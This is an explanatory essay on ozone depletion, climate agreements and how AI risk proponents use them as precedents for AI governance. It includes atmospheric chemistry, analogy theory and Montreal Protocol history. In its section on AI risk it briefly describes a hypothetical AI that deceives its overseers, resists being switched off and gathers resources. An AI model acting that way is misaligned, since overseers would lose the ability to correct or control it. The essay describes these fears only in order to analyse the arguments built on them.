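# Climate change and ozone depletion as models in arguments about AI risk

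## Ozone depletion, climate change and arguments from precedent

Ozone depletion and climate change are global environmental problems caused by gases that people release into the air. Governments dealt with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that many observers consider the most successful environmental agreement. They have negotiated over climate change for more than thirty years, but global carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising.

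AI risk proponents argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction and that governments should act in advance. They cite climate change as a warning about delay and the ozone treaty as proof that governments can act together before harm occurs. Some also want an expert panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate research. People who make these arguments from precedent reason that what was true of a past case will be true of a present one because the two share relevant features. Judging such arguments requires some knowledge of the atmosphere and the treaties, and a way to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones.

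### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancers and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, partly because they react with very few other substances.

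That same inertness makes CFCs dangerous. *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains the process. CFCs do not dissolve readily in rain, and little in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they accumulate there and winds spread them around the globe. Slow air movements then carry them up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine that attacks ozone.

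Once free, a chlorine atom (Cl) goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, which ultraviolet light has split from another molecule, to form O₂ and free the chlorine atom. Adding the two reactions together cancels the chlorine and leaves the net result, O + O₃ → 2O₂. Chlorine therefore acts as a catalyst, speeding up the destruction of ozone without being used up. According to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before a reaction with another gas interrupts the cycle, and many thousands during its whole stay in the stratosphere. The destruction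 stops when air sinks back to lower levels, which takes several years on average, and rain washes the chlorine out.

This cycle matters most in the upper stratosphere over the tropics and middle latitudes, where ultraviolet light is strong and single oxygen atoms are plentiful. Different cycles cause the ozone hole, the severe thinning over Antarctica each southern spring that scientists first reported in 1985. Reactions on the surfaces of very cold winter clouds over the pole build up large amounts of chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns, chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other or with bromine monoxide, in cycles that don't need single oxygen atoms and can run on weaker light. Ozone loss can then reach 2 to 3 per cent a day, according to NOAA.

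Researchers can check each step of this account. They have reproduced the reactions in laboratories, simulated their combined effect on computers, and measured reactive chlorine in the stratosphere from the ground, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The measured amounts match those needed to explain the observed ozone loss.

The Montreal Protocol, which every country has ratified, limited the production and use of ozone-depleting substances and, through later amendments, phased most of them out. By 2022 governments had phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controls, according to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer has been slow to respond because the gases stay in the air for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery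 trend*, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world if present policies stay in place. Ozone loss varies from year to year, and NOAA (2026) attributed a greater loss that year to the weather and judged the long-term recovery still on track.

### The greenhouse effect and the climate agreements

Sunlight passes largely unhindered through the air and warms the ground and oceans, which give the energy off again as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb much of this infrared and send part of it back down, which keeps the surface far warmer than it would be without them. Burning coal, oil and gas causes climate change by adding carbon dioxide to the air. The planet then loses less heat to space than it takes in from the Sun, and it warms until the two balance again. CFCs deplete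 ozone and are also strong greenhouse gases, so the two problems overlap, but people have for decades mistakenly blamed global warming on the hole in the ozone layer.

Governments have made three main agreements on climate change. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set the general aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate and started the yearly conferences. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for industrial countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement has every country set its own target, with the shared aim of keeping warming well below 2 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a scientific body that assesses published climate research for governments.

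### What AI risk proponents fear

The two main worries about AI are loss of control and misuse. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and some aim at superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers train such systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably confirm what aims a system has acquired. Proponents of the loss-of-control argument say that if those aims differed from what people want, a sufficiently capable system could deceive its overseers, resist being switched off and gain resources of its own, and people might have no second chance to correct the mistake. Misuse could involve a small group, or one person, using AI to design a biological weapon or disable a country's infrastructure. Neither catastrophe has happened, so the case for acting now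 rests on theory, experiments with existing systems and, to a surprising degree, comparison with other dangers.

### Testing an argument from precedent

Philosophers of science have a method for examining such comparisons. In a 1966 book, *Models and Analogies in Science*, the British philosopher Mary Hesse set the two cases side by side and sorted their features into known likenesses, known differences, and features of the first case that nobody has yet compared with the second. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, compares the Earth and the Moon from the standpoint of someone wondering whether people live on the Moon. With two more likenesses filled in, it looks like this:

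| Feature | Earth | Moon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Yes | Yes | Known likeness |
| Rocky surface | Yes | Yes | Known likeness |
| Turns on its axis | Yes | Yes | Known likeness |
| Atmosphere | Yes | No | Known difference |
| People | Yes | ? | Not yet compared |

There are three similarities and only one difference, but the argument is still worthless. People need air, and they cannot survive without it just because a place is round, rocky and rotating. Adding twenty more similarities of that kind would not help.

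The philosopher Paul Bartha makes this a general requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* summarizes his theory, a good argument by analogy must meet two conditions. In the first case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, with no critical difference preventing it. The Moon analogy meets neither condition. The connection between features and outcome may be a proof in mathematics, but in history it is usually causal, so the shared features must be the ones that produced the outcome.

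Some differences between a precedent and a new case strengthen the argument, so differences need the same scrutiny as similarities. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is a reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though today's very cold Mars is more like Antarctica, because cold hinders life and ancient Mars was probably warmer. Similarly, a feature of AI that made agreement easier than it was for CFCs would strengthen the ozone precedent, even though the table would list it as a difference.

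Hesse set stricter conditions. She required a causal connection in the first case, and she ruled out any analogy in which the two cases differed in some essential respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to both rules. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity he could make indoors, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his argument was still a good one. Which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. For example, the fact that CFCs are gases matters much more to someone asking how inspectors would catch a country that cheats than to someone asking whether governments will sign a treaty while scientists still disagree.

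Nobody can rerun the 1987 negotiations over the Montreal Protocol with one feature removed, so claims about why the treaty succeeded have to rest on historical evidence, and people who have studied it stress different causes. An International Science Council article mentions the small number of companies that dominated production, restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out, and money from rich countries to cover poorer countries' costs. It also reports the view of Charles Sabel and David Victor, in their book *Fixing the Climate*, that the treaty succeeded because its design let companies and regulators experiment and revised the rules as results came in. Which explanation is right affects how the precedent applies to AI. If the treaty succeeded because production was concentrated, the main question is how many companies can build the most advanced AI systems and how long that number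 will stay small. If it succeeded through experiment and revision, the number of companies matters less, and the harder problem is whether regulators can safely learn from mistakes when some could be irreversible.

### Existence proofs and forecasts

How similar two cases must be also depends on how much an argument from analogy is meant to prove. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that because other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, it was "not unreasonable to think" that they might hold life. Among later philosophers, Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little, but John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because so much about the planets was unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments that an idea deserves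 to be taken seriously from arguments that it has a particular degree of probability. Showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously does not establish how probable it is.

The Montreal Protocol is strongest as an existence proof. It shows that governments can head off a global danger by treaty, which is enough to refute anyone who says they never manage it. But it doesn't show how often they succeed, since a single success is compatible with a success rate of one in a hundred or nine in ten. A forecast needs that rate, and it needs the past attempts to resemble the next one.

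Treaties outside international trade and finance have often failed to achieve their aims, according to research by Hoffman and colleagues that *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises. The same research identified enforcement mechanisms as the main adjustable feature that could make treaties more effective. An AI risk proponent who picks the ozone treaty because it worked has selected the case by its result, so it is almost no evidence of how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. The same problem applies to climate change, since one long failure does not show that an agreement on AI would fail.

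Even as an existence proof, the ozone treaty shows only that countries can cooperate against a shared danger. A sceptic can accept this and still think that they cannot cooperate on AI, because each hopes to gain a military or commercial lead from it. Answering that objection requires a comparison of causes of the kind Bartha describes.

### The parallel debate over nuclear weapons

Climate change and ozone depletion are among several precedents used in arguments about AI risk, and they are not the most common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Some study the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, while others study deterrence, arms control treaties or the safety rules for power stations. Many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which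 inspects nuclear sites. Researchers on AI governance evidently rely heavily on precedents, and they have already debated much of what the comparisons with climate and ozone raise.

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapon, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus about its risks. Hatz replies that much of the literature does not depend on a close likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. It also offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals might find a plan that froze one country's lead in AI just as unfair.

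This is a reasonable defence of reading history, but it supports only the modest uses. Anyone who proposes to copy an institution because it worked still has to show that what made it work is present in the new case, so the differences between the cases matter. Hatz also cites two of the reviewed works, which caution that history offers no controlled comparison and that a single case is a sample of one. The proposal to control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium faces specific differences of this kind. Chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect. Uranium also has no equivalent of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can copy once somebody has released them.

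## What AI risk proponents use the two precedents to argue

AI risk proponents draw several conclusions from climate change and the ozone treaty, often more than one in the same interview. An objection that defeats one conclusion may not apply to another, so each conclusion has to be considered separately.

| Use | Precedent | Conclusion that proponents draw | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
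| Priority | Climate change | AI risk deserves as much attention as the largest global problems | Evidence that the danger is much smaller or less likely |
| Delay | Climate change | Governments should act on AI sooner than they acted on climate | Evidence that there is plenty of time, or that early action would achieve little |
| Feasibility | Montreal Protocol | Governments can agree on a treaty about AI | A difference between AI and CFCs that rules agreement out |
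| Institutions | IPCC | AI needs an expert panel of the same kind | Evidence that such a panel would not suit AI |
| Authority | Scientists' warnings about the atmosphere | Governments should listen to AI researchers who give warnings | Evidence that the AI warnings have a much weaker basis |

### Priority

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that the dangers Hassabis had in mind included AI that helps people make biological weapons.

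Hassabis's comparison with climate change shows how much attention he thinks AI deserves, but gives no reason to believe that the danger is so large. Few of his readers would dispute his stated premise that climate change is a major global challenge. He also assumed, without saying so, that AI could do harm on a similar scale and with a similar likelihood. Researchers established the danger from greenhouse gases through decades of measurement, but none of that evidence bears on AI.

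He was also more careful than the headline suggests. In passages that Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reprints, he said that the AI systems of the time posed no such risk, though the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. He added that no regulatory analogy was "directly applicable" to AI, although existing institutions offered useful lessons. These remarks are consistent with his comparison, because two dangers can deserve equal attention and still need different rules. The differences between software and greenhouse gases therefore do not count against his claim about priority.

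The first Slashdot reader to comment jokingly asked whether Hassabis meant that the people most responsible for the problem should ignore it and campaign against action. His comparison is ambiguous, but he complained in the same interview that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change, so he must have meant that AI risk should get the attention climate change deserves rather than the attention it has received.

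Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had gone further in May 2023, soon after announcing that he had left Google. He said in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) that he did not want to play down climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He thought the remedy for climate change was obvious, because people could stop burning carbon and things would eventually be all right. He said it was "not at all clear what you should do" about AI.

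The contrast is less sharp than Hinton made it. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on any system stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. "Stop training larger models" is as easy to recommend as "stop burning carbon", and the hard part in both cases is getting everyone to comply. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted researchers to put far more resources into working out what to do. The lack of a known remedy justifies that research, but it is not a good reason to expect a treaty, since negotiators need to know what they are asking countries to give up.

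Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, covered the interview for *Fortune*. The headline changed Hinton's claim from one about urgency, or how soon people have to act, to one about size, or how much harm will follow if they don't. The more urgent of two dangers can be the smaller one. The headline also dropped Hinton's "might".

By early 2026 some people no longer saw the contrast that Hinton had drawn. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, a post on a personal blog, Dahlgren suspected that AI risk and climate change both now lack political will more than technical solutions. She based this on a remark by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had once expected the problem of AI systems with the wrong aims to require some deep insight, but now thought that about forty measures, none especially hard, would remove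 much of it. That is one researcher's impression, and many of his colleagues would dispute it. If he is right, climate change is a closer precedent than Hinton supposed, and a more discouraging one, because lack of political will has been the most common obstacle to climate policy.

The best-known claim about priority is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The signatories asked the world to rank the danger of extinction from AI with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but did not mention climate change. Climate experts who signed it include Bill McKibben, who wrote an early popular book on global warming, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University.

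The organisers did not explain the omission in the statement or in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, instead pointed out that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and called for the same effort on AI. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he told the *New York Times* that the statement was short because a long menu of proposed measures "dilutes the message", which explains the absence of policies but not the choice of dangers.

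Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post that announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed at why it left out climate change. One thought that AI had more in common with pandemics and nuclear war, because fewer actors are involved and the harm could come abruptly. Another feared that a comparison with climate change would draw criticism from both sides in the United States, because the left would take it as indifference to climate change and the right would conclude that AI risk was just as fake. Someone else thought the omission was tactically correct, since many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. The statement's wording, "such as", does not exclude climate change, and Hassabis, who signed the statement in May, compared AI risk to climate change in October.

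### Delay

Proponents also use climate change to warn against responding slowly. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues observed that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warned that "for AI, decades could be too long". *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues supported the warning with figures on the pace of AI. Each year, companies were tripling their investment in training the leading models, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates meant that the effective computing power behind a leading model was growing about tenfold a year. By comparison, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air grows by less than 1 per cent a year. Bengio and colleagues thought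 that AI might outperform people across many critical domains in the 2020s or 2030s, though they did not claim to know when.

Their other stated premise is that being unprepared costs far more than preparing too early. Whether this justifies acting now depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that early action would remove, and c the cost of acting early. Early action is worthwhile if

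p × L × r > c

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 1 in 100 and the loss is a thousand times the cost of acting. Early action is then worth its cost only if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. How much of the risk action removes is fairly well understood for climate change, because each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted prevents a roughly predictable amount of warming. Nobody can estimate this with much confidence for AI, and Bengio and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problem in time. The delay argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that governments already know enough to do something useful.

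One of their proposals needs only a weaker version of this premise. They recommended rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches specified capabilities and relax if progress slows. Such rules impose little burden if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, so they can be worth adopting even when their benefit is doubtful. Investment in safety research is harder to justify, because the money is spent whether or not the danger appears.

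Proponents also explain the slow response to climate change in different ways, and so draw different lessons from it. In Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, McKibben blamed people's failure to heed the early climate warnings 35 years before, and thought it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) blames denial for holding governments back from controlling emissions, and urges people to call out the denial of AI risk in the same way. It adds that AI may be "less forgiving", because the climate warms by a few degrees over a century and AI could advance much faster.

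*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that even if everyone knew that existing methods could not keep highly capable AI systems from seeking power, some developers might still deploy them because they judged the risk to be lower or wanted profit or a competitive advantage. The paper calls climate change an "instructive analogy" because countries and companies kept burning fossil fuels after the danger was common knowledge.

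If people were slow to act because they did not listen, or because they believed deniers, better persuasion should shorten the delay. Persuasion would help much less if competition was the cause. Competition looks like the most relevant explanation for AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and their companies continued to build more powerful systems. Denial fits less well, because deniers reject what researchers have established, and Bengio and colleagues themselves acknowledged a lack of consensus about how extreme risks from AI would arise.

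Some differences between AI and climate change suggest that the response to AI could be quicker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and direct than harm from greenhouse gases, and easier to trace to its source. People tend to react faster to harm when they can see who caused it. A faster reaction helps only if the early harms are small enough to survive, which is one of the main points in dispute.

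Some arguments for acting quickly on AI do not rely on the climate comparison, and someone who finds that comparison weak would still have to answer them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, argues on its website that governments should act in 2026 because waiting would leave less room, technically and politically, for effective action. It also points out that leading companies rate their own newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse.

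### Feasibility

Proponents cite the Montreal Protocol when sceptics object that rival countries will never agree to restrain AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, has devoted a podcast episode to the ozone story, and the red lines campaign cites the treaty when people ask whether a ban is possible. The campaign began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of the IPCC. Its suggested bans include one on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and one on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

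In a Q&A updated in 2026, the organisers describe cooperation on such dangers as "entirely achievable", citing eight international agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. These agreements are reasonable evidence that such cooperation is possible. Governments negotiated the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, so mutual hostility does not make agreement impossible.

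But the organisers claim more than that such agreements are possible. They write that when inaction would be catastrophic enough, humanity has "consistently come together" to make binding rules. A list of successes cannot show how often this happens. The list also omits the climate agreements, the most obvious test of the claim. Some of its entries are weaker than the claim requires. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning is not binding, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The organisers cite that treaty as proof that smaller countries can create binding law without the great powers, but a treaty on advanced AI would achieve little without the few countries that build such systems.

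The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement on the list by which governments took a widely sold civilian product off the market, and private companies develop most advanced AI for sale. It is better evidence that governments will sometimes restrict a profitable industry than any arms control agreement is. It is weaker evidence that the United States and China will give up a military advantage.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue more cautiously in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter surveying AI risks, that the Montreal Protocol shows cooperation can work "when certain conditions are met". These conditions were a clear scientific consensus about the danger, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements to deal with the uneven costs. Technology transfer and financial help made joining attractive to developing countries. They also warn that AI develops faster than the problems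 that climate agreements address, involves a wider variety of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition, so governments may need new kinds of institution.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote the survey, is also a lead organiser of the red lines campaign. The survey appeared in the month the campaign began, yet the campaign's necessarily brief answer about feasibility includes none of the three conditions that connect the precedent to AI.

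How well AI meets the conditions depends on which treaty proponents have in mind. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would leave companies with most of what they now sell, much as refrigerator makers could switch to a different coolant. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit what some companies are trying to build, and it is unclear what would count as a substitute. The consensus that Grey and Segerie require is also easier to imagine for a specific, testable danger than for the loss of human control. Under either ban, governments could compensate countries that lose out, though nobody has worked out how much they would need to pay. The feasibility argument rests on the unstated premise that AI resembles CFCs in whatever made agreement possible, which is more plausible for narrow bans than for broad ones.

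### Institutions and authority

Hassabis also suggested that oversight of AI could start with a body like the IPCC. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman had recently proposed the same idea. Other proponents argue that governments should listen to worried AI researchers because they were wrong to neglect worried climate scientists.

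### Why refuting one argument leaves the others standing

An exchange under the 2023 forum post shows how easily people confuse these arguments. One reader asked why the statement on extinction had not mentioned the ozone layer. Another replied that the ozone problem had proved "trivially easy to solve", because substitutes for CFCs already existed and governments had only a couple of hundred factories to regulate, so the comparison would make AI look easy too. The first objected that people should rank dangers by the harm they would do if nobody intervened. That is the right way to set priorities, but the second reader was discussing feasibility, which does depend on whether substitutes are available.

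Any one of these conclusions can be true while another is false. In 2023 Hinton thought AI might be more urgent than climate change but considered a pause unrealistic. He later signed the call for red lines, which asks for something narrower than a pause. Someone who regards extinction by AI as fantasy can still accept that countries are able to agree on limits. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, a limit people can support without believing in superintelligence.

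If historians established that governments accepted the ozone treaty only because substitutes were cheap, and that AI has no such substitutes, proponents could no longer cite that treaty as evidence of feasibility. They could still cite the arms control treaties, and the finding would have no bearing on how dangerous AI is or how long governments can safely wait. If AI progress slowed so much that decades remained, the delay argument would fail, but a distant catastrophe could still deserve as much attention as climate change, and a treaty might become easier to negotiate.

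This independence is of limited help to proponents who want governments to negotiate a treaty on extreme AI risks immediately. Their recommendation depends on showing that the danger is large, that waiting is harmful and that agreement is possible, so a critic can refute it by refuting any one of those claims. The same evidence can also support one argument and weaken another. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after chemists first warned about CFCs. If an AI treaty took as long after the 2023 statement, governments would sign it in 2036, when the systems that worried Bengio and colleagues might already exist.

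## Whether the Montreal Protocol came before observed harm

People who cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can agree on AI often add that governments acted in time. The timing matters because no AI catastrophe has happened. If governments restricted CFCs because of a prediction, they might restrict AI for the same reason, but if they were responding to damage they had already seen, the precedent suggests that they will wait for something to go wrong with AI first.

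### The prediction and the spray-can bans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their theory in *Nature* in June 1974 without any evidence that the ozone layer was thinning. The amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so they reasoned that hardly any could be breaking down near the ground. They calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years, until ultraviolet light in the stratosphere split them and released chlorine. If production stayed at its 1972 level, the amount in the air would level off at 10 to 30 times what it was then.

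They did not estimate how much ozone the chlorine would destroy, but they compared chlorine with nitric oxide. Once CFC levels had stabilised, about 50 million chlorine atoms a second would form above every square centimetre of the Earth. Researchers studying high-flying aircraft had calculated that nitric oxide entering the stratosphere at the same rate would reduce total ozone by 6 per cent.

Molina and Rowland added that CFCs take a long time to drift upwards, so any ozone loss would probably keep growing for some time after anyone detected it. They also admitted that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that nobody knew much about how chlorine reacts on the surfaces of particles. The ozone hole later turned out to depend on such surface reactions.

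In 1975 a US government task force called CFCs a legitimate cause for concern and expected to restrict them unless new evidence removed the worry. According to Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays*, the National Academy of Sciences estimated in September 1976 that ozone would eventually fall by 2 to 20 per cent, most likely about 7 per cent, if CFC releases continued at their 1973 rate. Past releases should already have removed about half of 1 per cent. Nobody could have detected so small a loss, because ozone naturally fluctuates by up to 5 per cent in either direction.

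The Academy thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but could wait two years while researchers made better measurements. It calculated that halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1 per cent. US agencies did not wait. Within a month the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and two other agencies soon announced plans for pesticides and household cleaners.

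The United States banned the nonessential use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulation. In 1979, the European Community settled for a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to a chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

### Estimates that rose and then fell

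The Academy revised its estimate three times in the next eight years.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss if CFC releases continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2 to 20%, most likely about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The 1979 panel expected half of the loss to occur within 30 years. In *New assessments of ozone depletion*, Jacobs (1980) cited the panel's figure alongside a British government report, which said that scientists understood the subject too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The two later figures come from *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

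Most of the changes came from laboratory measurements of how fast certain reactions run. Chlorine in the stratosphere spends much of its time bound up in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. A hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment of a water molecule, can set it free again:

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

Between 1979 and 1981, chemists found that several reactions use up hydroxyl faster than they had thought. With less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, more chlorine would stay bound up and less ozone would disappear. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, Cicerone put the new estimate of ozone loss at perhaps 6 per cent. He added that further swings in the estimates would not be surprising, because most of the reaction rates were still very uncertain.

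The theory was much better supported than the estimates of ozone loss. Cicerone wrote that atmospheric measurements had supported every element of it, and that no serious doubt remained about strong ozone depletion at around 40 kilometres. Nobody could say how much total ozone would fall, because losses high up might let more ultraviolet light through and so produce extra ozone lower down.

No one had seen total ozone fall either. In 1981 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported the results of three groups that had looked for a trend in ground measurements from 1970 to 1979. They found changes of +0.8, +1.7 and +1.0 per cent, all small enough to be consistent with no change. One group worked for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, but the other two, at the universities of Wisconsin and Princeton, got similar results. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that when estimates of ozone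 loss came down, the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers".

This was the state of knowledge when governments met in Vienna in March 1985. Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, monitoring and cooperation, but the governments could not agree on limits for CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to ban CFC spray cans as they had, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The conference asked UNEP to continue the talks, with the aim of signing a protocol on CFCs in 1987 if possible.

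### The hole and the search for its cause

Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that ozone over the British stations in Antarctica had fallen considerably each spring. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the loss began in the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ozone layer over Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The hole was therefore already forming when the Academy lowered its estimates.

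According to a timeline by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), Japanese scientists at Syowa station measured unusually low ozone in October 1982 and presented the result at a symposium, but nobody recognised its significance until the following year. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-wrote the 1985 paper, at first thought that the ozone decline was peculiar to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest. In August 1985 NASA showed satellite images that confirmed the decline.

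Forecasters had not expected so large a loss. Most had used models that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, and had concluded that total ozone would change little for at least a decade. Other researchers often took that result as an estimate for the whole world. Farman and colleagues argued that the Antarctic losses showed how inadequate this was.

They were much more tentative about the cause. They saw no sign that air movements had changed, and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, which "could account" for the losses. They were right about the chlorine, but the chemical route they proposed was not the main one. Other scientists had explanations that did not involve CFCs. Some thought air low in ozone was rising from below, and others thought a recent peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds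 that destroyed ozone.

Two expeditions tested these explanations. In 1986 a team led by the American chemist Susan Solomon measured gases from the ground at McMurdo station and found far more reactive chlorine than ordinary gas chemistry could explain. This was strong evidence against the solar and air-movement theories, but it didn't yet show that ozone was falling in the same places that chlorine was rising. In August and September 1987, a converted spy plane flew from southern Chile into the hole, and its instruments recorded ozone dropping sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The best-known recording dates from 16 September, the day governments signed the treaty in Montreal.

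### What governments agreed in 1987 and 1990

Formal negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986 and took nine months. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the day it opened for signature. The treaty took effect in January 1989, and governments tightened it in London in June 1990.

| Substances | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
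| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1992 | Phase-out by 2000, except for essential uses |
| Ten other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | No limit | Complete phase-out by 2005 |

The original treaty was even weaker than it looks in the left-hand column. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay every step by ten years, and a large enough majority of the parties could vote to cancel the final cut. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, halving production would only slow the rise of chlorine in the stratosphere.

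In March 1988, between the Montreal and London agreements, the Ozone Trends Panel settled the question of what caused the Antarctic hole. The panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, concluded that the main cause was man-made chlorine. It also reanalysed the ground measurements and found that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 over a band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe, with winter declines of up to about 6 per cent. This was the first convincing evidence of ozone loss over heavily populated areas.

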